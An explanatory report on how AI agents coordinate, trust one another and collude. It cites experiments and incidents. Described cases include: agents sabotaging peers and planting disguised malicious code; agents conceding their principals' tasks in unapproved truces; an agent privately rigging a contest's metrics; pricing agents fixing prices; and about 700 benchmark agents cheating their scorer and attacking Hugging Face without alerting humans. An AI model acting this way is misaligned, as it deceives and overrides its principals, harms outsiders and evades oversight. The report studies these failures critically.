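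Fights broke out with every model. The agents quickly decided that the others were obstructing them on purpose, when each was only following its own instructions. They protected their own work and sabotaged the rest, stopping one another's programs, shutting one another out of the machine and planting malicious code, some of it disguised as another agent's. The researchers sorted the endings into four groups:

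| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent gave up and refused to take part |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going on after four hours |

With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many truces, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions, removed their malicious code, apologised in messages left with the code and asked for a human. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote "I behaved badly" about a program it had hidden from the others.

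The 98 per cent figure reflects how the episodes ended more than how the agents behaved along the way. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and making peace. Anthropic observes that more capable models can resort to force more quickly and aren't necessarily better at coordinating. The experiment also did not include mixed groups, and three copies of one model may find a truce more easily than agents from different companies because they are likely to find the same proposals reasonable.

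In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents invented a contest in which they would build the application in each language, measure its performance and let the winner keep the backend. The agent assigned to Rust, a language known for fast programs, considered which measurements would look neutral to the others and still favour Rust. In its private reasoning, it warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won one of these contests, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript handed over the backend and gave up their own instructions.

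This worked remarkably well as a way of stopping a fight. The losers kept an agreement that nobody could enforce, which the commitment problem gives reason to doubt they would do. But the agents were now disagreeing about how to choose the language instead of which language to choose, and whoever proposed the criterion had an advantage. A coin toss would have been less biased. Speed also wasn't necessarily what the principals cared about. One of them might want TypeScript because the whole team can read it, and the contest didn't measure that.

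The losing agents also made a concession they had no authority to make. An agent told to get server time on good terms can accept 4 hours instead of 6 and still serve its principal, but an agent told to move a backend to TypeScript fails its principal if it agrees to Rust. The principals hadn't agreed to the agents' truce, and one of them would get a Rust backend by default.

### When to stop and ask

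Asking takes time, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how bad a mistake would be. If an answer takes an hour and undoing a wrong migration takes forty, an agent should ask whenever it thinks its chance of being wrong is above 1 in 40. An agent that finds two others whose instructions are as plausible as its own should put that chance at about 2 in 3, so it should ask even if the answer takes all day. In Project Deal, the better model's advantage was worth about $2.50 per item, which is less than a ten-minute conversation about each offer would have cost.

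Principals can reduce the number of questions by stating their limits in advance, as Anthropic's employees did when they named their prices. But limits don't cover everything. One employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned, a mistake that one question would have prevented. Anthropic does not recommend letting agents trade without any approval in real use, and Bansal and colleagues favour keeping people involved in high-stakes purchases.

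Besides asking about price, an agent should stop and ask before it takes away someone else's access or destroys their work. An instruction to rewrite a backend, for example, doesn't include permission to do either. The agent should also ask before it accepts a deal that would mean abandoning its task, even if the procedure looks fair. Instructions usually have unstated limits like these. In Anthropic's example, a request to buy new shoes implies the right size and a sensible budget.

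An agent that stops alone may lose. In the episodes that ended in passivity, the last agent still working got its way. Each agent therefore has a reason to keep fighting while it waits for an answer. The three agents could have avoided this by first agreeing to leave the Python version running and change nothing, then reporting the conflict to all three principals.

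## How does an agent decide which peers to trust?

If three agents agree to stop work and report a conflict, each has to expect the other two to stop too. None can watch the others closely enough to be sure, so each has to decide whether to believe them. Trusting a peer here means relying on it without being able to fully check its action or report in time.

### Competence, honesty and goals

Suppose A says it will be off the server by three. A could run late because it misjudged how long its job would take, which is a failure of competence. It could be dishonest, knowing that the job needs until five but saying three anyway. Or it could intend at noon to finish by three, then overrun because of its goals, since its principal wants a better forecast and doesn't care about B's job.

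B needs different evidence to judge A's competence, honesty and goals. A's past running times can help B judge its competence, and comparing A's earlier reports with the server log can help B judge its honesty. To judge A's goals, B has to consider what A's principal would gain from the extra time. The outcome alone often doesn't show which of the three was at fault. The coding agent that ticked off a check it had never added may have been careless or dishonest, and its partner would have been left with the same broken code in both cases.

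In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) suggest that most current agents have no hidden agenda against their users. They expect this to matter less as agents start to deal with agents that serve other people, because an agent can't know what a peer's principal has told it to do. They also note that current models tend to be overconfident even when wrong, so an honest agent may still give its peer a bad estimate.

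### When relying on a peer is worth it

Let $p$ be the chance that A keeps its word, $G$ what B gains if it relies on A and A does so, and $L$ what B loses if A doesn't. Relying on A is worthwhile when

$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

Suppose B could book a slower machine as a backup, at a cost of 10. If B trusts A and A leaves on time, B saves the 10. If A overruns, B misses its deadline and is 40 worse off than with the backup. B should therefore skip the backup only if $p$, the probability that A leaves on time, is above 40/50, or 0.8. If the possible loss were also 10, the threshold would be 0.5. B can therefore reasonably trust the same peer with one job but not another, even when $p$ is the same for both.

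If B could check in advance whether A will finish, at a cost of $c$, it would skip the backup only when the answer was yes, and its expected payoff would be $pG - c$. With $p = 0.75$, that is $7.5 - c$, so any check that costs less than 7.5 is better than booking the backup every time. This is why Tomašev and colleagues treat ease of checking as a basic property of a task. An untrusted peer can still supply a mathematical proof, because the recipient can verify it. Open-ended research is harder to check, so it needs either a trusted peer or extensive supervision.

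### From a record to a probability

B can't observe $p$ directly and has to estimate it from A's record. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple way to do this. If A has kept $r$ promises and broken $s$, its score is

$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

The formula comes from treating every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. After $r$ kept promises and $s$ broken ones, the probability of each value is proportional to $p^r(1-p)^s$. This is a beta distribution, and the score is its average. That average equals the fraction of promises kept after adding one imaginary kept promise and one imaginary broken one to the record, so a newcomer starts at 1/2.

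If A has kept eight promises and broken two, it scores 9/12, or 0.75. B would then expect 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −2.5 from relying on A, so B should book the backup. Four more kept promises in a row would raise A's score to 13/16, or 0.81, and B could then rely on A without the backup.

The score doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. A newcomer and a peer with 50 promises kept and 50 broken both score 0.5. For a single decision, B can treat them alike. Over many decisions, B can learn more by trying the newcomer, because one kept promise would raise the newcomer's score to 0.67 but barely change the other peer's. So it makes sense to try newcomers on jobs where a failure would do little harm.

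### Old evidence and second-hand evidence

As ElSalamouny (2009) points out, the plain beta model assumes that an agent's chance of success never changes. But an agent's behaviour can change overnight if its principal switches to another model. Jøsang and Ismail therefore allow a forgetting factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, that multiplies all earlier evidence with each new result. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the latest promise counts as 1, the one before as 0.9, and the one before that as 0.81. A's score then falls from 0.75 to 0.66 if its two broken promises were its most recent, and rises to 0.79 if they were its first.

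Forgetting also limits how high a trust score can go. At $\lambda = 0.9$, even an endless perfect record counts as no more than ten kept promises, so no score can exceed 11/12. Under the decision rule, B could then never rely on anyone when the possible loss was more than eleven times the gain.

B can learn faster if it also asks others. Suppose C reports that A kept $r$ promises to it and broke $s$. B shouldn't count this as its own experience, because C may be wrong or lying. If B has found C reliable $R$ times and unreliable $S$ times, Jøsang and Ismail's rule reduces C's report to

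$$r' = \frac{2Rr}{(S+2)(r+s+2)+2R}, \qquad s' = \frac{2Rs}{(S+2)(r+s+2)+2R}.$$

With $R = 5$ and $S = 1$, C's report of eight kept and two broken shrinks to about 1.7 kept and 0.4 broken. If B knows nothing else about A, A's score is then 0.66. If C is a stranger to B, $R$ is zero and C's report has no effect.

In Jøsang and Ismail's system, an agent's reputation for keeping its side of a deal also determines how much its reports count. But an agent can do excellent work and still lie about its competitors. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each agent judges every message it receives and keeps separate ratings of a peer's work and of its reports about third parties. The agent accepts a report if it already trusts the reporter or if the report is close enough to its own opinion, but gives even accepted reports less weight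 than its own experience. Trust in the reporter matters because an honest warning about a peer that has only just started to cheat will differ sharply from what everyone else believes.

Li and colleagues tested the system on multiple-choice questions with five agents, three of which had instructions to mislead the others. The group scored 83.0 per cent with the ratings and 33.3 per cent without them. But a single agent running the same model and reasoning step by step also scored 83.0 per cent, and the same model did the judging. The ratings kept the group from scoring below what one honest member could score alone. They would help less with a claim like A's finishing time, which B can't work out for itself.

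### How agents can fake a reputation

Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, partly from rating each other favourably and partly from making some honest sales first. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

Such a fraud is easier when one owner can invent the accomplices. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, and a new public registry for agents shows how common it can become. ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents' identities and customers' feedback on blockchains, which are shared records that no single party controls. It launched in January 2026, and more than 170,000 agents registered within months. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all the activity on three blockchains up to 13 May. They looked for reviewers whose accounts got their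 first money from the same source, directly or through a chain of other accounts.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents with no other feedback | Median cost of one rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

Accounts funded from the same source may not have the same owner, but the largest groups of them also gave one agent after another the same scores and labels. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but they can get round this by opening another account. At least 98.7 per cent of the feedback on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever paid the agent or given it a task.

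The registry's built-in summary is a plain average with almost no limit on the size of each rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single extra rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. The standard's designers expected other services to filter and combine the ratings, but Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer-reputation systems this would need did not yet exist. A beta score would block the extreme rating, but agents could still buy false positive ratings. On Base, A could get the four extra reports of kept promises it needs to pass B's threshold for about one cent.

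However, there was little money to steal. The median agent on Base had received 70 cents in payments, and at most 15 per cent of the registered agents on any of the three blockchains had a valid file and a working address. Xiong and colleagues did not check whether anyone lost money because of a false rating.

The recommended defences against manipulated feedback are to use the median rating instead of the average, require evidence of a real transaction, make influence more expensive as the stakes rise, and cap the weight of each owner rather than each account. The median alone would do little on Base, where 92.6 per cent of all feedback came from flagged reviewers. Requiring evidence of a transaction helps only somewhat, because an owner can pay its own agent from a second account and get the money back. The cap most directly addresses the problem of one owner using many accounts, but it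 requires knowing who the owners are.

An agent can also abandon a bad record. If A has kept two promises and broken eight, it scores 0.25, but it can return to 0.5 by registering under a new name. After keeping four more promises, it scores 0.83, higher than an agent that has kept eight and broken two. Jøsang and Ismail left this problem open and assumed that agents cannot change identity. A designer could give newcomers a lower starting score, but removing the advantage completely would require starting them as low as the worst cheat, and then nobody would deal with an honest newcomer.

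Identities under ERC-8004 are transferable, so a dishonest owner may be able to buy a name with a good record. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) therefore argues that an identity should cover more than a name or an account. It should tie together the operator, the service's address, the model or software version, the agent's permitted payments and tasks, and evidence of its past behaviour.

Even a genuine record under a permanent name can mislead when the stakes change. *Towards Trust and Reputation as a Service in a Blockchain-based Decentralized Marketplace* (2024) describes a seller that earns an excellent reputation with cheap goods and then defrauds buyers in another part of the market. After 20 honest sales worth $1 each, a seller scores 21/22, or 0.95. Jøsang and Ismail suggest weighting feedback by the value of the transaction. If a $100 sale counts as one full observation, the 20 small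 sales count as a total of 0.2 and the score is 0.55. This makes the fraud more expensive to prepare, but a patient seller can still build its record with large sales and cheat on the largest.

### Identity, proof, deposits and limits

An agent can have grounds for trusting a peer other than the peer's past behavior. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) reports a classification by Hu and Rong that includes proof, stake and constraint alongside reputation, each of which covers a different part of the risk.

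| Ground for trust | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Who sent a message | Whether the message is true |
| Proof of what was done | That a specific step was carried out correctly | Whether it was the right step |
| A deposit | That failure will cost the agent something | Whether the agent is able to succeed |
| Limits on access | How much direct damage the agent can do | Whether its reports are true |

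*Decentralized Multi-Agent System with Trust-Aware Communication* (Ding, Twabi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to verify who said what. Each agent has a cryptographic identifier. When B sends A a request, it also publishes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. A encrypts its answer, publishes a hash of the encrypted answer, and releases the key once B has met a condition such as payment. Neither can later deny or rewrite what it sent. If A gave a false finishing time, the permanent record wouldn't help B detect that when it needed the answer, but it would support a later complaint.

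Agents also have to act on the identities they are shown. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports that agents with email and chat accounts sometimes obeyed people other than their owners during a two-week trial.

Agents can check that a calculation is correct without seeing the data behind it, using a zero-knowledge proof. *DAO-Agent* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this when several agents contribute to a task, such as choosing investments, and divide the reward by how much each one added. A coordinator privately calculates the shares by scoring every possible subgroup of the agents, then publishes a proof of the result. Verifying the proof takes the same amount of computation however many agents took part. Hashes fix the agents' outputs beforehand, so none can change its work after seeing the others'. The proof shows only that the coordinator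 applied the scoring formula correctly. The formula itself could still be flawed, for example by rewarding lucky guesses.

If A puts down a deposit, B doesn't need to believe that A is honest. Suppose the deposit is $D$ and goes to B if A overruns. At $p = 0.75$, B expects $0.75 \times 10 - 0.25 \times (40 - D)$, which is positive once $D$ is above 10. So a deposit smaller than the possible loss is enough to make the deal worthwhile for B, even if it does nothing to improve A's behaviour. To deter deliberate cheating, the deposit must exceed what A would gain, as in the swap of slots, and must be larger still if A might not get caught. If overrunning is worth 12 to A and B can prove it half the time, $D$ must exceed 12/0.5, or 24. In *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of rules for agent economies, an agent that behaves badly loses part of its deposit and part of its reputation, and it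 loses access to work if its reputation falls too low. Any such scheme needs someone to decide when an agent has failed, and it also penalises honest agents for their mistakes.

Limits reduce how much B can lose. If the server cuts A off automatically at half past three, B may lose at most 20 instead of 40. The threshold then drops from 0.8 to 0.67, so A's score of 0.75 is high enough. Tomašev and colleagues similarly recommend stricter controls for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, than for drafting an email. Access controls can't protect B from bad information, however, because a peer with no access to anything can still wrongly say that the server is free.

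Most of this is still at the proposal stage. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, an August 2026 overview, describes the existing work as mainly local protocols, architectural proposals and isolated prototypes. ERC-8004 has a third registry for independent checks of agents' work, but as of May 2026 Xiong and colleagues had not found it running on any of the three blockchains.

### Too trusting and too suspicious

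Without such support, an agent has to judge its peers by what they say. Anthropic tested this in two experiments that require opposite habits.

In the first, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't observe. Four scripted scouts reported to it, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept its accuracy near 0.85, while the Sonnet models fell to 0.62. Anthropic compared the models with a simple rule that ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. That rule works well against a liar that never adapts, but a cleverer one would tell the truth until a decision mattered, like the seller with the cheap goods.

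The second experiment used a "hidden profile", a design that psychologists developed for groups of people. Four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all had favoured the worse option, and the facts that favoured the better one were scattered among them. They discussed the choice and then voted. Groups running Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority in about 85 per cent of 400 episodes. Groups running the other models did so in between 17 and 36 per cent. If each agent had voted by tossing a coin, the better option would have won a majority 31 per cent of the time, so discussion mostly led these groups to agree on the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

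Suspicion hurts here because it discounts information that only one agent has. Suppose all four agents know three points in favour of candidate X, and each also knows one point in favour of Y that nobody else has heard. Each agent starts out preferring X by three points to one, although together they have four points for Y and three for X. If they share everything and believe each other, Y wins. But if each agent gives only half weight to a point that a single colleague vouches for, Y gets 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 and X wins with 3. The same caution would have helped with the scouts, where a report that disagreed with the others was often a lie.

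Anthropic concludes that adjusting an agent's general level of suspicion would fix one problem and worsen the other. It contrasts this with courts, which discount the word of interested witnesses but protect a lone witness. In the two experiments, the lying scout contradicted others who had seen the same thing, whereas the agent with the decisive fact about Y contradicted nobody. An agent that penalised contradiction but not novelty would therefore catch the scout and still accept the fact. Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so an agent can evidently be good at both.

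More trust would not help a failed group in which no agent mentioned the decisive facts. Anthropic's scores don't separate these groups from those that heard the facts and dismissed them. When the facts never came up, a better remedy would be to have every agent list what it knows before any agent states a preference.

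## When does agreement among agents harm people outside the group?

Agents that trust each other and keep their promises can also use those abilities to harm others. Suppose A and B agree to book every slot on the server between them, so that a third agent, C, never gets one. A and B have coordinated successfully, but they have harmed C's principal. This is collusion, which means cooperation among agents that harms people outside the group. If A and B take turns in the same way but leave enough slots for C, they harm nobody.

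### Three ways to arrive at one price

Suppose three shops sell the same lamp, an agent sets the price in each, and all three charge $20. They could have arrived at this price in several ways:

- **Explicit agreement.** The agents exchange messages and settle on $20.
- **Tacit agreement.** The agents never discuss prices, but each stays at $20 because it expects the others to answer a price cut with cuts of their own.
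- **Similarity.** The agents are copies of one model. Each works out a price from the same information and gets $20, without considering what the others will do.

Customers pay the same whether the shops' agents agree explicitly, agree tacitly, or choose the same price because they are copies of one another, but the remedies differ. Blocking private messages makes explicit agreement harder but leaves tacit agreement intact. Hiding the shops' prices from each other would disrupt a tacit agreement, though copies that each calculate $20 on their own would still charge $20. Strictly speaking, the copies aren't colluding, because they aren't cooperating.

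### The Bertrand pricing game

Economists often study price competition with a game that goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Suppose each lamp costs the shops $10 wholesale, and 120 customers each want one lamp and will pay up to $20. The customers all buy from the cheapest shop, and shops that tie for the lowest price split them equally.

| Prices | Lamps sold | Profit |
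|---|---|---|
| All three shops charge $20 | 40 each | $400 each |
| One shop charges $19.99 and the others $20 | 120 by the cheaper shop | $1,198.80 for the cheaper shop, nothing for the others |
| All three shops charge $10.01 | 40 each | $0.40 each |

At $20, any shop can nearly triple its profit by cutting its price by one cent. The others then have the same reason to undercut it, and prices fall until all three charge $10.01. That price is an equilibrium because a further cut would leave no profit, and a shop that raised its price would lose all its customers. Customers together pay $1,198.80 less than they would at $20.

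If the shops set prices every day, they have a reason not to undercut each other. Restraint in the repeated prisoner's dilemma required $\delta \ge (T-R)/(T-P)$, where $\delta$ is the weight on tomorrow's payoff. Here the temptation $T$ is about $1,200, the reward $R$ for keeping to the high price is $400, and the payoff $P$ in a price war is close to zero. The shops can sustain the $20 price if $\delta$ is at least about 2/3. With eight shops, each earns only $150 at the high price but could still earn about $1,200 by undercutting, so the threshold rises to 7/8. For $n$ shops the threshold is about $1 - 1/n$, so larger groups find it harder to keep prices high.

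### Anthropic's sellers

Anthropic ran a Bertrand game with between three and eight agents. Each agent faced the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they colluded. In round 1, one of them wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

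This is a clear case of explicit agreement. A seller whose only goal is profit has an obvious reason to suggest it, even without any ill will towards customers.

Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and the agents used a public price board to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but competition can also produce matching prices. If the wholesale price is $10.00, three shops competing as hard as they can might all charge $10.01. Anthropic doesn't report how far above the wholesale price the agents' prices were.

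Even a high price wouldn't settle the question. An agent might copy a rival's price because it seems a reasonable guess, without realising that it could gain by undercutting. For tacit collusion, the agents must keep their prices high because they expect retaliation if they don't. Researchers could test for this in several ways:

- **Force one seller to cut its price for a few rounds.** Sellers that are competing will follow it down and stay there. Colluding sellers are more likely to punish the cut with low prices of their own and then go back up together.
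- **Announce that the next round is the last.** If fear of retaliation was keeping prices high, they should fall, because nobody can retaliate after the last round.
- **Hide the board.** If the prices still match, the agents are probably reaching the same answer separately.

The agents' private reasoning would also be useful evidence, especially if an agent wrote that it was keeping its price up to avoid a price war.

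### Copies that choose alike

Similarity is a plausible explanation because copies of one model often make the same choice when they have many options. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents picked the same branch name. In another, Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction without giving them a subject, and several agents in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to create something impressive, more than half of the agents built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures that they could have warned each other about.

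When agents repeatedly make the same decision about money or supplies, they can harm people outside the group. Suppose thirty hospitals use copies of one model to choose a supplier of surgical gloves. If the model ranks the same factory first every time, a fire there leaves all thirty hospitals short. Each agent acted reasonably, and testing any one of them would not have revealed the problem. Copies can also exhaust a shared resource if they all use it at once.

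In the pricing game, similarity among sellers could keep prices high without messages or threats. A seller that knows its rivals are copies might reason that they will make the same price cuts it does. It would then expect to earn $400 if everyone charges $20 and $399.60 if everyone charges $19.99, so it would leave its price alone. But copies don't reliably reason this way. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all cheated at the same moment. In a market, this would start a price war, which would benefit customers.

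### The pull of the majority

Agents can also become more alike by copying each other. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances*, August 2026) measures how strongly this happens.

In each simulation, half of the agents start with one option and half with the other. The options are the letters k and z, so there is no reason to prefer either, and the researchers swap the letters at random to cancel out any bias. At each step, the simulation picks one agent, shows it a list of everyone else's current choices and prompts it to choose an option to support. The agent has no memory of earlier steps, and the researchers don't instruct it to agree with anyone.

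If $N_+$ of the $N$ agents support the first option and $N_-$ support the second, the lead of the first option is

$$m = \frac{N_+ - N_-}{N}.$$

The chance that the next agent chooses the first option is roughly

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right],$$

where $\beta$ is the majority force, the strength of the agent's tendency to follow the majority. Physicists use the same formula to describe how the atoms in a magnet line up. It fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against a small majority.

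Suppose 30 of 50 agents support k, so $m = 0.2$. With $\beta = 0$, the next agent chooses at random. With $\beta = 1$, it chooses k about 60 per cent of the time, which matches k's current share, so the lead stays about the same. With $\beta = 3.75$, it chooses k about 82 per cent of the time, and the lead grows quickly. Small chance majorities therefore start to grow when the majority force passes 1.

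Full agreement needs a stronger force. Even when everyone else supports k, an agent still picks z with probability $1 - P(1) = 1/(e^{2\beta}+1)$, or approximately $e^{-2\beta}$. A group of $N$ agents will therefore contain about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters at any time, and this is less than one only if

$$\beta > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N.$$

The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, the majority force also weakens as the group grows, so at some size it falls below the threshold. Beyond that size, the time needed to reach consensus grows exponentially, and in practice the group never gets there. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this limit for several models:

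| Model | Largest group that reliably reaches consensus |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | More than 1,000, the largest size tested |

The evidence is thinnest for the largest groups. For example, the time GPT-4 Turbo needed to reach consensus with 1,000 agents comes from a single run. The ten models date from 2023 to mid-2024, so even the newest was two years old when the journal published the study. More capable models could generally reach consensus in larger groups, which suggests that current models could do so in larger groups still, but only new measurements could confirm this.

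The comparison with people in the title is weak. It relies on Dunbar's number, an estimate that a person can maintain about 200 relationships, and no people took part in the experiment. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* points out that people coordinate through relationships, language, institutions and shared goals, whereas these agents saw only a list of choices. The agents had no task, no reward and nothing to disagree about. The study shows that they follow majorities, but not that they can divide up work or understand what others intend. It also isn't evidence of collusion, because the group gains nothing and harms nobody by settling on a choice.

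Following the majority becomes risky when one of the options is bad. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, a follow-up not yet peer reviewed, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) replaced the letters with opposing opinions on subjects such as environmental policy. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, according to Dolan (2026) in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*. Groups of 50 agents often settled on a view against their own preferences or safety training because it had gained an early majority. A few agents programmed never to change their minds could change the whole group's view, and the group kept the new view after the researchers removed them. Someone who wanted to misuse such a group might therefore need to control only a few of its members temporarily. But the opinions in these tests had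 no consequences, and agents might be harder to sway if they had a job to do.

How readily agents conform may also depend on who they think the others are. Dolan describes a second unreviewed study in which agents compared the lengths of lines. They made no mistakes alone, but often gave a wrong answer after reading that a group had chosen it. They conformed more when the group was described as "scientists" or "judges" than as "kids" or "chatbots". In the experiment with k and z, the standard instructions called the other agents "your friends", so agents that know they are dealing with other programs may follow the majority less. The Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya's *Group size effects in multi-agent large language model (AI) systems* (2026) reports that a group's biases can change in strength and form as the group grows, so a safe result with ten agents doesn't guarantee one with a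 thousand.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of agents cooperated against an outside company without anyone having planned it. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, and meant each to work alone. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, some of these agents found they could leave each other messages.

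OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

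The agents reinvented many of the methods that honest peers use to coordinate. They divided the work, set up mailboxes, and let one another put tasks on hold or veto them. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, although nobody had put it in charge. When the agent responsible for a shared file stopped replying, another announced a countdown and waited for objections before replacing the file. After a case of mistaken identity, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically. METR believes the group achieved things none of its members could have achieved alone, but couldn't tell how much of the coordination was useful and how much was a distraction.

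METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about how the test was scored, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 were following an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives. METR used an AI model to classify the motives and did not check the classifications in detail.

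The agents also mistakenly believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They already knew how to produce answers that would pass, but hundreds of them spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI was not running. None of them corrected the others.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some agents ran experiments that risked their own tasks to get information for the group. Many of these experiments would leave the agent unable to finish its task if they failed, and would help only later agents if they succeeded. The organisers mostly looked for volunteers that had little time left or believed they had already spoiled their chances.

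One agent also pressured another that had promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. It urged the reluctant agent to "please honor commit", arguing that the agent had nothing left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent concluded that fairness required it to go ahead, though METR did not confirm that it did so. Cohen and Levesque's theory of teamwork treats this kind of reliability as a virtue, but here the group was trying to cheat.

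The agents did not always put the group first. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments prepared to run it on itself, but decided the risk to its own task was too high and removed it minutes before finishing. Still, METR saw no sign of agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing, and found very few explicit trades. A game theorist would expect more free-riding among agents that are each scored on their own task. METR couldn't investigate why there was so little, but one researcher said OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, and the agents may have applied this training where nobody wanted it.

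Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another suggested emailing a real person to ask for access to some data, but asked the group first. A third vetoed the email as manipulative, and the agent that had suggested it obeyed. So the group could enforce a rule that protected an outsider, even while its members were attacking a company. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one. Some reported problems to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

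The attack fits the definition of collusion, since the agents cooperated at the expense of Hugging Face. Unlike price-fixing, it benefited no principal. The agents in the pricing game made money for their sellers, whereas these agents were trying to deceive the company that ran them.

METR's investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and warns that the model's summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. The message counts are more reliable than any claim about the agents' motives.

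Agents can also harm outsiders through ordinary helpfulness. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) found that agents with separate tasks did each other favours that bypassed a required review and sometimes damaged the work of an absent team.

### Do groups of copies predict mixed groups?

Most of this evidence comes from groups in which all or nearly all the agents ran the same model. De Marzo and colleagues used one model per group, and about 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were copies of one internal OpenAI model. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claudes. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

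Agents that run different models should still be able to agree explicitly, since they need only a shared interest and a way to exchange messages. The Hugging Face incident offers some support for this, because about 5 per cent of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol and joined the rest, which ran another model. But both models came from OpenAI and may have had similar training.

Tacit agreement is more fragile. In the lamp market, a single shop that always charged $10.50 would take every customer, and the others could win them back only by cutting their prices. One such shop can therefore protect customers if it can supply enough lamps. A market whose sellers use different models is more likely to contain one, though different models may also learn to avoid price wars, as competing firms run by people sometimes do.

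Mixing models from different companies should do most to reduce harm that comes from agents being similar, but these models still share some habits. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, for example, most of their programs used an alphabetical code.

De Marzo and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of what mixing might do to conformity. Suppose half of a large group has a majority force of 3.75 and the other half chooses at random. The lead then settles where

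$$m = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(3.75\,m),$$

which gives $m \approx 0.47$, so about 74 per cent of the agents support one option. The group no longer reaches consensus, but it still leans heavily towards whichever option happened to get ahead. This calculation assumes that each agent responds to the majority in the same way as it would in a group of copies, which the researchers did not test.

The mix of models in a real market depends on which ones people choose. Eight competing shops may look independent to their customers, but if six of them use the same model to set prices, the market will be much closer to Anthropic's experiment than one would expect from the number of shops.

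## Can people and autonomous agents work as peers?

Adding a person to a group of agents makes the group more varied. It usually also makes the members less equal, because most agents have a principal who can correct them or switch them off.

A person and an agent are equal in a task if either may propose a change, object to one, or take over part of the work, and equal in authority if neither may overrule the other. Suppose Maria, an analyst, and an agent are editing a report on what her company spends on servers. The agent may rewrite her summary or tell her that a total is wrong. If they still disagree, Maria decides, and she can close the program at any time. They are equal in the task but not in authority, so they aren't peers in the strict sense.

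Maria can be a strict peer of somebody else's agent. If the finance department's agent edits the same report, neither can give the other orders. But the agent has a principal in finance who can give it orders, so a dispute that Maria and the agent can't settle goes to Maria and that principal.

### What joint work requires

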